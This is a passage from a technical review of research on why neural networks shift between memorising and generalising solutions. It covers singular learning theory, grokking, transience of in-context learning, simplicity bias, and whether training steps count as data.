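- With an intermediate number, it should have a lower loss but a higher λ, so ridge regression leads first and memorising overtakes it.
- With many tasks, its loss should be only slightly lower and its λ much higher, so the crossover comes very late. (Why ridge regression persists at high T is a question for a later section.)

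So for the explanation to hold, the loss gap must shrink as T grows, and the memorising solution's λ must rise with T and pass ridge regression's λ at about the point where transience begins.

Carroll and colleagues confirmed the first trend by calculating the loss of both ideal solutions. For the second, they could measure λ only in trained networks, because λ depends on how a particular network implements a solution. They took the value for ridge regression from the network trained on unlimited tasks, and the values for memorising from the networks that ended up memorising.

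The memorising networks' λ rose with T and passed that of ridge regression as transience set in. This is the strongest result in the study because the researchers estimated λ from the loss around each network's final weights, rather than choosing it to fit the timing of the switch, as Wurgaft and colleagues had to do with their exponents.

Above T = 32, however, the memorising networks' λ unexpectedly levelled off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned only an incomplete version of the memorising solution. The plateau weakens the explanation in the range where transience is clearest. Loss on new tasks reached its lowest point at step 3,180 for T = 32 and at step 14,700 for T = 128. If λ really stopped rising, the shrinking loss gap would have to account for nearly all of that delay.

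Alternatively, the plateau may come from the estimates. Carroll and colleagues used an effective sample size of 30. Theory recommends n / log n, which reaches 30 at about 150 examples and is much higher for a large dataset. At such a low setting, the sampler explores a fairly wide region, so the result may differ from the coefficient close to the minimum. Most of their sampling runs looked stable, but those for fully trained networks with few tasks had not settled. Most runs also failed one standard convergence test, which the researchers set aside because the remaining drift was small in practice.

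They also estimated λ throughout training. In some networks at the lower end of the intermediate range, λ jumped around the time they did best on new tasks, as it should if a simple solution was giving way to a complex one. At higher values of T, the jump was weaker or absent. The switch there overlapped with a general decline in λ across all the networks, which may have hidden the jump. The solution that shaped the middle of training may also have differed from the one the network reached at the end, in which case the earlier solution's λ was never measured.

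The comparison is only qualitative. Carroll and colleagues did not put their measurements into the formula to predict the step at which each network would switch. Doing so would require knowing how many examples a training step is equivalent to, and whether a Bayesian result applies to gradient descent, which the section on training time discusses.

### Why grokking does not follow from the leading terms

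In transience, the memorising solution fits the training data better. In grokking, both solutions can fit it almost perfectly, so the loss gap is close to zero. The first part of the formula then disappears:

log posterior odds for the general solution = (memorising λ − general λ) × log n

If the general solution has the lower λ, the right-hand side is positive at every n above 1, so more data strengthens the preference for that solution and never reverses it. *Patterning* (2026) states that λ determines which solution the posterior favours among alternatives with equal loss. The leading terms therefore give no crossover and don't explain why networks return to memorising when their dataset shrinks.

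Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover switches that reduce complexity, and say that the smaller terms of the formula are needed to describe them. For example, suppose the memorising solution's λ is higher by 5, but a fixed term, such as the prior, favours it by 40 nats. The penalty for its higher λ is about 35 nats at 1,000 examples and 46 at 10,000, so the preference switches from the memorising solution to the general one near 2,980 examples. But researchers know much less about these smaller terms than about λ, and an explanation predicts little if they can be chosen freely.

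A crossover could also occur if the memorising solution's λ rises with n. The formula treats each solution as a fixed region of weight space as n grows, but a memorising solution has to change for nearly every new example, and its λ may grow with the number of stored answers. If it does, the general solution could have the higher λ on small datasets and the lower one on large datasets. This would match the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues derived from weight norms.

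Neither route explains the delay in grokking, because the formula gives a fixed preference on a fixed dataset, while the network changes only after long training.

### An attempt to predict the delay

Lakkapragada hypothesised that the delay between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. He borrowed the idea from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to energy.

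He trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. For each of those, he estimated λ before and after the switch, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the time taken. The fitted line sloped downwards, which he counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but the points were widely scattered.

The support is weaker than that suggests. As written, Lakkapragada's equation implies a line that slopes upwards, so it is unclear which relationship the data confirmed. Also, the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the two states, not just on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work that would allow a more direct test.

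He repeated the analysis on 60 very small networks that pass through several abrupt changes while learning to compress their inputs. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when he used a different method to detect the changes. He judged the result inconclusive.

In a footnote, he reports a case where the ranking was the reverse of the one predicted. On a task with sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower λ than a model that generalised using a suitable set of waves. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't contradict a comparison of two solutions in one network. But it does show that a low λ alone doesn't mean a model has found the general rule.

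### Complexity falls as a network groks

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that λ determines which solution is statistically preferable on a fixed dataset, while the training process determines when the network reaches it. They explicitly do not treat training time as n.

The researchers trained two-layer networks, in which each neuron squares its input, on 40% of the sums modulo 53. In the main experiment, they averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The networks soon fitted the training data but did poorly on the remaining sums. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the remaining sums climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. Since the researchers estimated λ from the training data alone, its fall could not just be test accuracy measured another way. The pattern also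 appeared with other moduli, network widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

This matches the rise and fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues measured. So two quite different measures suggest that grokking ends in a simpler solution, but neither shows that the drop in complexity causes the network to generalise.

Cullen and colleagues also measured the average curvature of the loss, a more traditional indicator of flatness. Like λ, it peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. But once accuracy had levelled off, curvature began to rise while λ kept falling. This can happen because a network may depend on fewer directions in weight space while the loss becomes steeper along those that remain. It may also help explain why Fan and colleagues found that the low-loss region shrinks during grokking, since the region's volume at a given loss depends on steepness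 as well as on λ. It would not fully explain the disagreement, because Cullen and colleagues saw curvature fall during the switch itself.

The paper's mathematics supports the account less well than its measurements do. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for λ in these networks. For the memorising stage, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights adapt. For a network with 1,024 neurons and sums modulo 53, λ then lies between about 2,800 and 27,100. In the general stage, both sets of weights count towards λ. Each neuron has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights but loses one effective parameter to rescaling, leaving 158. λ is half of 158 × 1,024, or about 80,900.

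Taken at face value, these formulas give the general solution a λ about three times the highest value for memorising, the opposite of what the account requires. The comparison is uneven because one formula counts a single layer and the other counts both. Cullen and colleagues describe the larger figure as a reference value and note that a network effectively using fewer distinct neurons would have a lower λ. To get below 27,100, the general solution could effectively use at most about 343 distinct neurons out of 1,024.

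Experiments by Cullen and colleagues do not settle whether measured complexity behaves as predicted. The final λ grew in proportion to the number of neurons, as the formula predicts, but it would also do so if networks of every width effectively used the same fraction of their neurons. The size of the estimates can't settle the question either, because changing only the sampler's settings made the estimate for the same trained network vary by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed and relied on relative changes.

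Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak in λ. Cullen and colleagues suggest that faster learning steers networks away from the most complex memorising solutions, though they present this as an interpretation, not a consequence of the theory.

To connect λ to the critical dataset size, researchers would need to show that the memorising solution's λ grows with the number of examples while the general solution's does not. Neither study of grokking tested this, because both kept the training set at 40% of the available sums.

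## Does more data move networks from simple cues to complex ones?

Grokking and transience both involve a memorising solution and a general one. The crossover result should also apply to two solutions that use different features of the input. For example, a network can identify water birds by the water in the background or by the shape of the bird. The background is easier to learn but misleading when the bird is on land, while the shape works anywhere. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used two-part codes to predict how many examples a network needs before it switches from one feature to another.

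### Three cues in one image

Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 or more. The digit's shape determined the label, except that the researchers could flip a chosen share of the labels at random. Colour was a second cue, and its meaning depended on which of two *environments*, or sources of data with their own patterns, the image came from. In one environment, digits labelled "5 or more" were red and the others green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

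The third cue was a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge. Each environment had its own set of random watermarks, so a network that memorised them could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label. In a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks, only the shape would still be reliable.

Marty and colleagues studied two scenarios. In the first, there were no watermarks or flipped labels, and a quarter of the images came from the second environment. Colour predicted the right label for 75% of images, and shape could predict it for all of them. In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and gave each environment 50 watermarks. Because they chose the colours after flipping the labels, watermark and colour together always predicted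 the right label.

### The order in which a compressor adopts them

As in the biased-coin example, more data favors a solution over its rival only if its loss is lower. Each switch must also be to a more complex solution, because a simpler one with lower loss would have won from the start.

The accuracies imply a loss of 0.811 bits per image for colour in the first scenario and 0.610 bits per image for shape in the second. The more accurate solution in each scenario has an ideal loss of zero. To illustrate the crossover points, suppose that the colour solution takes 20 bits to describe, the shape solution 420 and the watermark solution 4,000.

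| Switch | Loss gap (bits) | Difference in cost (bits) | Crossover point (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour to shape, colour 75% accurate | 0.811 | 400 | 493 |
| Colour to shape, colour 90% accurate | 0.469 | 400 | 853 |
| Shape to watermark, 15% of labels flipped | 0.610 | 3,580 | 5,870 |
| Shape to watermark, 5% of labels flipped | 0.286 | 3,580 | 12,500 |
| Shape to watermark, 15% flipped, watermark solution 8,000 bits | 0.610 | 7,580 | 12,400 |

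A network needs more data to switch away from a simple cue when that cue is more predictive or the competing cue is more complex. In the second scenario, the switch is unwelcome because the network abandons a reliable cue for one that works only in the training environments.

### Pricing a feature by how fast a network learns it

Marty and colleagues used *prequential coding* to replace illustrative complexity costs with measured ones. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can train the same network, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. Early labels take more bits to encode because the network has not yet learned the feature. The complexity cost is the total of these extra bits, measured relative to the network's final loss.

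Suppose a network's loss on new images is 1 bit per image for the first 100, 0.6 for the next 100, and 0.2 from then on. Its total excess over the final loss is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4, or 120 bits. A half-trained version that stops at a loss of 0.6 has an excess of 100 × 0.4, or 40 bits. Marty and colleagues included such partly trained versions among the candidates, so the learner could choose a version that had partly learned a feature before one that had fully learned it.

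They measured each feature separately by training networks on images with all the other features shuffled, so the prediction depends on the networks more than it may seem to. In the example, the 120-bit version overtakes the 40-bit one at 200 images (80 ÷ 0.4), exactly when the network learned it. For a single feature, the method therefore mostly reproduces the network's learning curve. The real test is whether the learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network uses when several are present.

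A general-purpose compressor might also rank the features differently. The receiver already has the images, so a program could collect the 100 watermarks from them and would need only about 100 more bits to assign them all to environments. A program that recognises handwriting would probably be much longer. This kind of network uses shape before watermarks because it learns shape from fewer images, regardless of which feature has the shorter program.

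### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on training sets of many sizes. They trained each network from random weights until its performance levelled off, so n is the number of distinct images. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled that feature across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

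In the first scenario, the networks relied on colour with small datasets and on shape with larger ones. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then gave way to the watermarks. The researchers also varied the accuracy of the colour cue, the share of flipped labels and the number of watermarks. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Predictions that were always ten times too high could have the same correlation, but Marty and colleagues plot the points and report that they lie close to the line where the two are equal. (One caption states that more watermarks bring the switch forward. The formula and the main text both imply a delay.)

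The networks shifted gradually, not all at once as predicted. Each candidate in the theory uses only one type of feature, but a real network can use a mix of both. The result also comes from one simple network design and one artificial task, because the measurements require training a new network at every dataset size.

### Networks that keep the simple cue

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger preference for simple features. Its experiments used data in which a single straight cut through one coordinate gave 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates could give 100% but needed several cuts. The networks used only the simple coordinate. A tenth of the examples carried no information on that coordinate, so the loss gap was about 0.1 bits per example, or 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. Shah and colleagues note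 that networks learn the more complex rules quickly in practice, so by the prequential measure these rules should not take many bits to describe, and a compressor with enough data would have switched to them.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explain how training can slow a network's move from a simple cue to a complex one. In their model, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and a third input matches the label most of the time. The network learns this shortcut first. As it becomes confident on the examples that the shortcut gets right, those examples affect the weights less and less, so the network learns the true rule very slowly. They prove that if the shortcut is accurate enough, the network still relies on it after seeing as many examples as it would have needed to learn the rule without the shortcut.

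The delay is far longer than it would be for an ideal compressor. With 100 inputs, naming one input takes 6.6 bits and naming a pair takes 12.3. If the shortcut is 90% accurate, the loss gap is 0.469 bits per example, so a compressor whose language suits these rules would switch from the shortcut to the two-input rule after about 12 examples. In a simulation with those values, the shortcut still suppressed the rule even though every training step used 5,000 new examples. With a less accurate shortcut, some neurons learned the rule around step 500, after 2.5 million examples, while others kept the shortcut. More data can therefore shift a network towards the complex feature without removing the simple one, and the number of examples needed may depend more on training than on the length of either rule.

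### Pretraining changes the price

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied a similar shift in RoBERTa, a language model trained first on general text and then on a specific task. They trained 12 versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes that differed in two ways. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". Test sentences in which the two cues disagreed showed which one the model had learned.

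Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical cues when those were the only ones available, but preferred the superficial cues when both were. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words favored the grammatical cues with some regularity. Both cues fitted the training sentences perfectly, so neither gave a lower loss, which suggests that the preference changed because the complexity penalty did. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining may lower the penalty on a complex feature before the task begins. The number of words may not be the only cause, because the 30-billion-word dataset also included news and other web text that the smaller ones did not.

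Warstadt and colleagues then created a small loss gap by replacing up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical cue classified correctly. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch. The crossover formula shows why such a small share can matter. A cue that fails on 1% of sentences has a loss of at least 0.081 bits per sentence, which offsets a 100-bit difference in complexity after about 1,240 sentences. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this would take about 8,800 sentences.

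### What a short description guarantees

A short description limits how badly a solution that fits the training data is likely to do on new data. A solution with a true error rate of at least ε has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of getting all n training labels right. At most 2ᴷ solutions have a description of K bits, so the chance that at least one of them has an error rate that high and still fits the training data is at most 2ᴷ × e^(−εn).

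For the illustrative 4,000-bit watermark solution, 100,000 images are enough to guarantee an error rate below 2.8% with 99% confidence. At the solution's crossover point of 5,870 images, the guaranteed limit is 47%, hardly better than guessing. A solution can therefore have the shortest total message before the guarantee becomes useful, because the guarantee depends on K/n and not on the length of a competing solution's message. The guarantee also applies only to new images from the same mixture of environments, so the solution could do no better than chance on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

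*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* tries to derive a guarantee from *prequential regret*, the length of the prequential code minus the final network's total loss on the training labels. This is close to the quantity that Marty and colleagues measured. The paper proves that, on average, regret is at least the description length of the trained weights if the network fits its training data well and the weights don't almost identify the labels.

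As stated, the bound on test error that follows rules nothing out. Its proof includes the length of a description of which examples were in the training set. With ten training and ten test examples, there are 184,756 possible splits. Even the worst split, with no errors in training and ten in the test, has a probability of 1 in 184,756, and the bound excludes only rarer events. The same happens with datasets of every size, so the bound always allows every test label to be wrong.

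In the paper's experiments with 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. Regret is therefore a useful warning of overfitting on images from the same collection, but it cannot show whether a network has learned a feature that will work on images from other collections. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) found that a misleading feature can lower test loss when it has the same correlation with the label in the test data as in the training data. The benefit does not carry over to data in which the misleading and reliable features vary independently.

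### Would less data help?

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can act as regularisation (a restraint on complexity). Their second scenario supports this, since networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With the earlier illustrative costs, if colour is 75% accurate, shape is 85% accurate and the watermarks are present, shape leads from about 2,000 images to about 5,900. If colour were 90% accurate, shape would have both a higher cost and a higher loss, so it would not lead at any dataset size.

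Choosing the right amount of data therefore requires knowing the complexity and accuracy of every cue, including cues that nobody has noticed. A stronger penalty on complexity might also keep the network relying on shape, without discarding images, because doubling every cue's complexity term in the formula has the same effect on the ranking as halving n. Marty and colleagues did not test this, since they kept their penalty on large weights fixed. Adding images from new environments should also help, because the network would have more watermarks to memorise.

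Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital source or two, and tested every network on both sources. They divided patients into four groups, by source and by whether they had the disease, and measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. Adding the second source lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), although it made the training data more like the test data. Disease rates differed between hospitals (pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of images in one dataset and 1.3% in another), so a network could partly predict disease by recognising the hospital. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where that shortcut works and fell in the groups where it fails.

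When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the original one, the share of comparisons with lower accuracy rose from 43% to 51%. Mixing hospitals had reduced accuracy, and the extra images had partly offset the loss. This is consistent with the watermark result, because the hospital appears to be an easy cue. Networks trained only to detect disease often encoded enough information to separate hospitals perfectly, even hospitals absent from their training data. When the misleading cue is simple, as in the first scenario, less data increases reliance on it. Limiting data can help only if the misleading cue is the more complex one.

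Compton and colleagues also tried discarding images so that each disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but in some cases training on the balanced data gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on either one hospital's data or the unbalanced mixture.

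## Does more training count as more data?

In the formula for posterior odds, n measures the amount of independent evidence, which longer training does not always increase. Three quantities are easy to confuse. The number of *distinct examples* counts each example once, however often the network trains on it. The number of *examples seen* includes repetitions. The number of *optimisation steps* counts adjustments to the weights, usually one per batch of examples.

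A Bayesian learner gains nothing from seeing the same example again. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A solution that gives heads a probability of 0.6 saves 2.9 bits on those tosses compared with one that gives 0.5, too little to offset 10 bits of extra complexity. If we counted the same record ten times, as if it were 1,000 tosses, the saving would be 29 bits, and we would wrongly conclude that the coin was biased.

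Three experiments show how much the amount of training and the amount of data can differ. Carroll and colleagues gave their regression transformers new sequences at every step. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, using the whole training set at every step. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20.

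| Experiment | Distinct examples | Examples seen | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | About 154 million | About 154 million | 150,000 |
| Kataria, 30% of sums modulo 113, longest possible run | About 3,830 | About 575 million | 150,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, tiny network | 1,000 | 4.5 million | 225,000 |

The regression experiment is the only one in which n can pass the crossover point during a run. In the arithmetic experiment, n is fixed and determines only which solution should win in the end, so the delay must come from the training process. Kataria found delays between memorising and generalising that ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The delays shrank by more than a factor of ten as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 3, a change that adds no data.

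### Why gradient descent may not follow the posterior

A posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, and it depends only on the prior and the data. Gradient descent starts from one setting and may never reach the most probable solution, for instance if every route there first raises the loss. Its progress also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate (the step size) and the number of steps.

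Chen and colleagues compared the two processes in a network small enough to analyse exactly. It takes in six numbers, all but one of them zero, compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its weights assign each input an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions they studied the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient, λ (8.5 against 7), because it fixes three more parameters and each adds a half to λ.

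The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew random samples of weights from the posterior at many dataset sizes and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

They then trained the network by gradient descent, starting some runs near a square so that the network would pass through poor solutions first. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the losses of known polygons, and then dropped suddenly. The estimated λ rose with each drop. Training therefore moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows. But the training set had 1,000 examples throughout, so more data cannot have caused these changes.

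The two processes also differed at the last switch. With 1,000 examples the posterior favours the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that this move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. They conclude that there is no necessary relation between Bayesian switches and switches in training, and propose a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, that when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some value of n, though the reverse need not hold. Most of the switches they observed seemed to fit the hypothesis, and their analysis of two others was inconclusive.

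Carroll and colleagues cite this work to justify applying the free energy formula to transformers, but they attribute the resemblance between training and Bayesian learning to an "as-yet-unknown principle". Loss and λ are central to that principle, though nobody has yet specified how. One reason to expect some resemblance is that the posterior concentrates around the same points on the loss surface that shape the paths training takes. This could explain why the two processes reach similar solutions in a similar order, but it gives no way to convert training steps into a number of examples.

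Wurgaft and colleagues found that the learning rate affects how closely training follows the Bayesian path. At a constant rate, their networks levelled off before fully memorising. To explain this, they drew what they call a very rough parallel with an older result about random sampling, which showed that a sampler is more likely to settle in the most probable state if it is cooled slowly. When they repeated the urn and regression experiments with a learning rate that rose briefly and then declined, the networks followed the predicted path more closely.

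Longer training could make the networks level off again, and a small change in the number of steps during which the learning rate rose could remove much of the improvement. Wurgaft and colleagues also used a declining learning rate in their test of the time of transience because it improved agreement with the theory. Their test therefore supports the formula under a favourable schedule, but is weaker evidence for ordinary training at a constant rate.

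### A race between copying and memorising

If training does not have to follow the posterior, explaining transience may not require a complexity cost. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain it by how fast a network learns each solution. In their task, the network receives 100 items labelled +1 or −1, followed by an exact copy of one of them without its label. The items come from a fixed set of T, so the network can find the missing label either by copying it from the context or by memorising all T labels.

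Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer memorised when T was well below 10,000 and learned to copy when T was well above it. The memorising part of the network, trained on its own, could learn every set they tried, up to 50,000 items, so a shortage of storage doesn't seem to explain the switch. To explain it, they built a simplified model that adds a score from a copying part to a score from a memorising part.

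The two parts affect each other only through the loss. Copying improves at a rate proportional to the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label, so if memorising finishes first, no error remains to drive the learning of copying. The time needed to learn copying does not depend on T, but the time needed to memorise grows roughly as T^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise. Copying is therefore learned first when there are enough items.

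The model also predicts how the threshold changes with context length. Doubling the number of items in the context doubles the time needed to learn copying, so memorising can finish first at a higher T. The threshold should therefore grow as the context length raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In the transformers, the measured exponent was about 1.41. This is good evidence for the model, because the researchers obtained the 0.7 from separate memorising networks rather than by fitting it to the transformers.

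After the network learns to copy, little loss remains, so memorising continues very slowly. Copying fades only if there is a penalty on its strength, w. Training then keeps w near the value at which

(error left by memory) × e^(−w) = penalty × w

With a penalty of 0.001, w is about 5.2 when the error is 1. As memorising reduces the error, w falls to about 1.7 at an error of 0.01 and about 0.09 at 0.0001. Memorising makes copying redundant, and the penalty removes it. Here the penalty falls on the general solution, whereas in the Bayesian account the complexity penalty falls mainly on the memorising one.

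Observing transience without a weight penalty would therefore distinguish this explanation from the Bayesian one. Carroll and colleagues observed it in regression networks trained without weight decay, so a penalty on copying cannot be the general cause. It may still be the cause in Nguyen and Reddy's task. The final item there is an exact copy, so copying can reach almost zero loss. With almost no loss gap between copying and memorising, the Bayesian account would not predict a switch to memorising.

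Two of their other results are harder to explain with a posterior. Near the threshold, they trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never learned to during training. Their model predicts this split because the time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on one of the starting weights. A posterior does not depend on the starting weights, and near a crossover, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts that every network will blend the two solutions.

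For the other result, Nguyen and Reddy changed the training data so that every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind. With random labels, one kind is usually slightly more common, and always guessing that kind is correct about 54% of the time. Removing this weak clue hardly changes the loss or complexity of either full solution, so a Bayesian comparison of the two should barely change. But the threshold rose a lot, and many more networks failed to learn copying. The clue apparently gives gradient descent a direction to follow before copying works well enough to help.

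Gibson and colleagues suggest how explanations based on speed and on storage can both be right. In their Markov-chain networks, the better general method took about the same time to form however many chains there were, while memorising took longer as the number grew. Speed therefore sets a first threshold in the number of chains, below which networks memorise before the better general method can form. The storage limit described earlier sets a second, much higher threshold.

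### Using whichever solution is more accurate

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the switch by changes in accuracy. In their theory, a network learns one predictor that uses the context and another that uses memory, and a gate learns which to rely on for each input. When the network has seen few examples of a class, the predictor that uses the context is more accurate. As it sees more examples, the one that uses memory improves and the gate shifts towards it. They found similar patterns in a transformer trained on artificial data, and found that real language models can lose in-context learning when made to memorise more information.

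This theory needs no prior against the memorising solution. Complexity matters only because a complicated function takes more examples to learn accurately. The amount of data matters separately for each class of input, so a network should memorise common classes while it still uses the context for rare ones. By contrast, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives a single pair of weights for the whole network, so it predicts one switch for all classes.

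That difference would not rule out every Bayesian account, since one could apply a separate complexity penalty to each memorised class. Suppose storing a class takes 20 bits and shortens the encoding of the data by 0.1 bits each time the class appears. The reduction offsets the storage after 200 appearances, which takes 20,000 sequences for a class that appears in 1% of them and 2 million for one that appears in 0.01%. This account also predicts that common classes switch first.

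The timing of each switch would be a better test. Under the gate theory, the network should start relying on memory roughly when memory becomes the more accurate guide. Under a Bayesian account, memory's gain in accuracy must first outweigh the penalty for its complexity, so the network should keep using the context for a while after memory becomes more accurate. Researchers could look for this lag by measuring the accuracy of the memorising circuit on its own and comparing it with the network's output.

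### Two solutions that share a layer

The explanations so far treat the two solutions as separate. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the two can share parts, so that learning one speeds up learning the other. They trained two-layer transformers on a version of the earlier handwritten-character task. The context contained only two labelled characters, and the model had to label another drawing of one of them. There were 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each.

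When copying from the context faded, the networks ended up relying on both memory and context. They used memory to identify the right label but could produce it only if it appeared somewhere in the context. When the researchers removed the right label from the context, accuracy was barely above chance.

Both solutions use the second layer to find a label in the context and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer, which at first links each label to the character before it and later stops doing so. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the same network. Except for versions from the very start of training, the networks behaved almost exactly as before.

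They then trained a network on data with randomly reassigned labels, so that only copying could work, and learning stalled. When they gave the network the finished second layer from an ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly. Copying had therefore emerged more easily when memorising was also possible. But if they first trained a network on data that only memorising could solve, until that solution had fully formed, copying never appeared after they switched to the ordinary data.

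Training differs most clearly from the Bayesian account when memory is made useless. This removes the main alternative to copying without changing copying's complexity, so a posterior over the two solutions should favour copying at least as early as before. Instead, copying took much longer to learn. A Bayesian comparison of two finished solutions cannot account for parts that training builds for one and reuses for the other.

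To explain the later switch, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which the two solutions share some parts and compete over others. The copying solution is faster to learn but has a small error that never disappears. The model learns copying first and then switches to the other solution, as the real networks do. If the researchers set this error to zero, the model keeps copying.

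They tested this by making the drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label, which made copying easier. The ability then lasted in both the small networks and a 12-layer transformer. However, it fades so slowly in the larger network that it had not disappeared completely even in the ordinary run. The result does not favour one explanation over the other, because the Bayesian account also predicts that copying should last when it has no loss gap to make up.

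Speed and complexity are also hard to separate in these experiments. In the mathematical model, the memory-based solution is slow to learn because its own part contains 160 numbers, compared with 20 for copying. Adding tasks also makes memorising both longer to describe and slower to learn. A cleaner experiment would slow one solution without making it more complex, for instance by lowering the learning rate only for the weights it uses. If the speed-based explanation is right, this could change which solution appears first, but it would not change a posterior based on loss and complexity.

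### How long grokking takes

Kataria measured the effect of data and network size on the time needed to grok. He trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with every combination of four training fractions, three widths, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. Of the 384 runs, 356 finished, and 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297, he fitted

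steps to grok ∝ data^(−2.04) × width^(−0.27) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

where data means the fraction of all possible examples in the training set. Doubling the data cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 4.1, while doubling the width cuts it by only about 1.2. Because every step uses the whole training set, doubling the data also doubles the examples processed per step. Measured in examples seen, grokking is therefore about twice as fast, not four times.

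The width result is much less certain. It comes from only three widths (128, 256 and 512), and its standard error is 0.10. Within two standard errors, doubling the width could cut the number of steps by anywhere from 5% to 28%. If the computation per step grows with the square of the width, as Kataria estimates, doubling the width would require about 3.3 times as much total computation to grok.

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time, or 82% with extra terms for combinations of settings. The fit excludes runs that had not grokked by the end, so the formula may underestimate times under difficult conditions. The effects were in the same directions in a second analysis that included those runs.

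In this fit, quadrupling the learning rate halves the number of steps to grok. A comparison of loss and complexity doesn't include the learning rate, so the time to grok cannot depend only on which solution is preferable. The effect of data is easier to connect with the efficiency account, because the general solution's advantage under weight decay increases as the dataset grows, and weight decay may therefore move the network towards it faster.

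But a power law has no critical dataset size. If we extend it to 5% of the sums modulo 113, about 640 examples, it predicts that grokking takes about 39 times as long as with 30%. Varma and colleagues saw ungrokking at roughly that size, which suggests that a network might never grok with 5%. Kataria's smallest training sets contained 30% of the examples, so his fit describes speed well above the critical size and can't show where grokking becomes impossible.

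### When more data slows learning

More data does not speed up learning on every task. When So and colleagues trained transformers to fill in the DNA score tables, the models needed the fewest updates, on average, to succeed on new pairs of strings at an intermediate dataset size, and more at larger sizes. In three-digit multiplication, extra data reduced the number of updates at first and then made little difference. These averages leave out runs that had not succeeded within 50,000 updates, so they may understate the updates needed at dataset sizes where only the fastest runs succeeded.

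To find out why tasks differ, the researchers used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. All the tasks had the same format and training settings, so only the rule varied. As the dataset grew, the number of updates soon levelled off under Rule 110 but eventually rose under Rule 90. Under Rule 150, the networks had trouble generalising at all within the time allowed.

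In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. When the cells are random, knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so a network must use both. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will predict the result slightly better than chance by accident. That neighbour is typically right about 55% of the time in 100 random cases, but only about 50.5% in 10,000.

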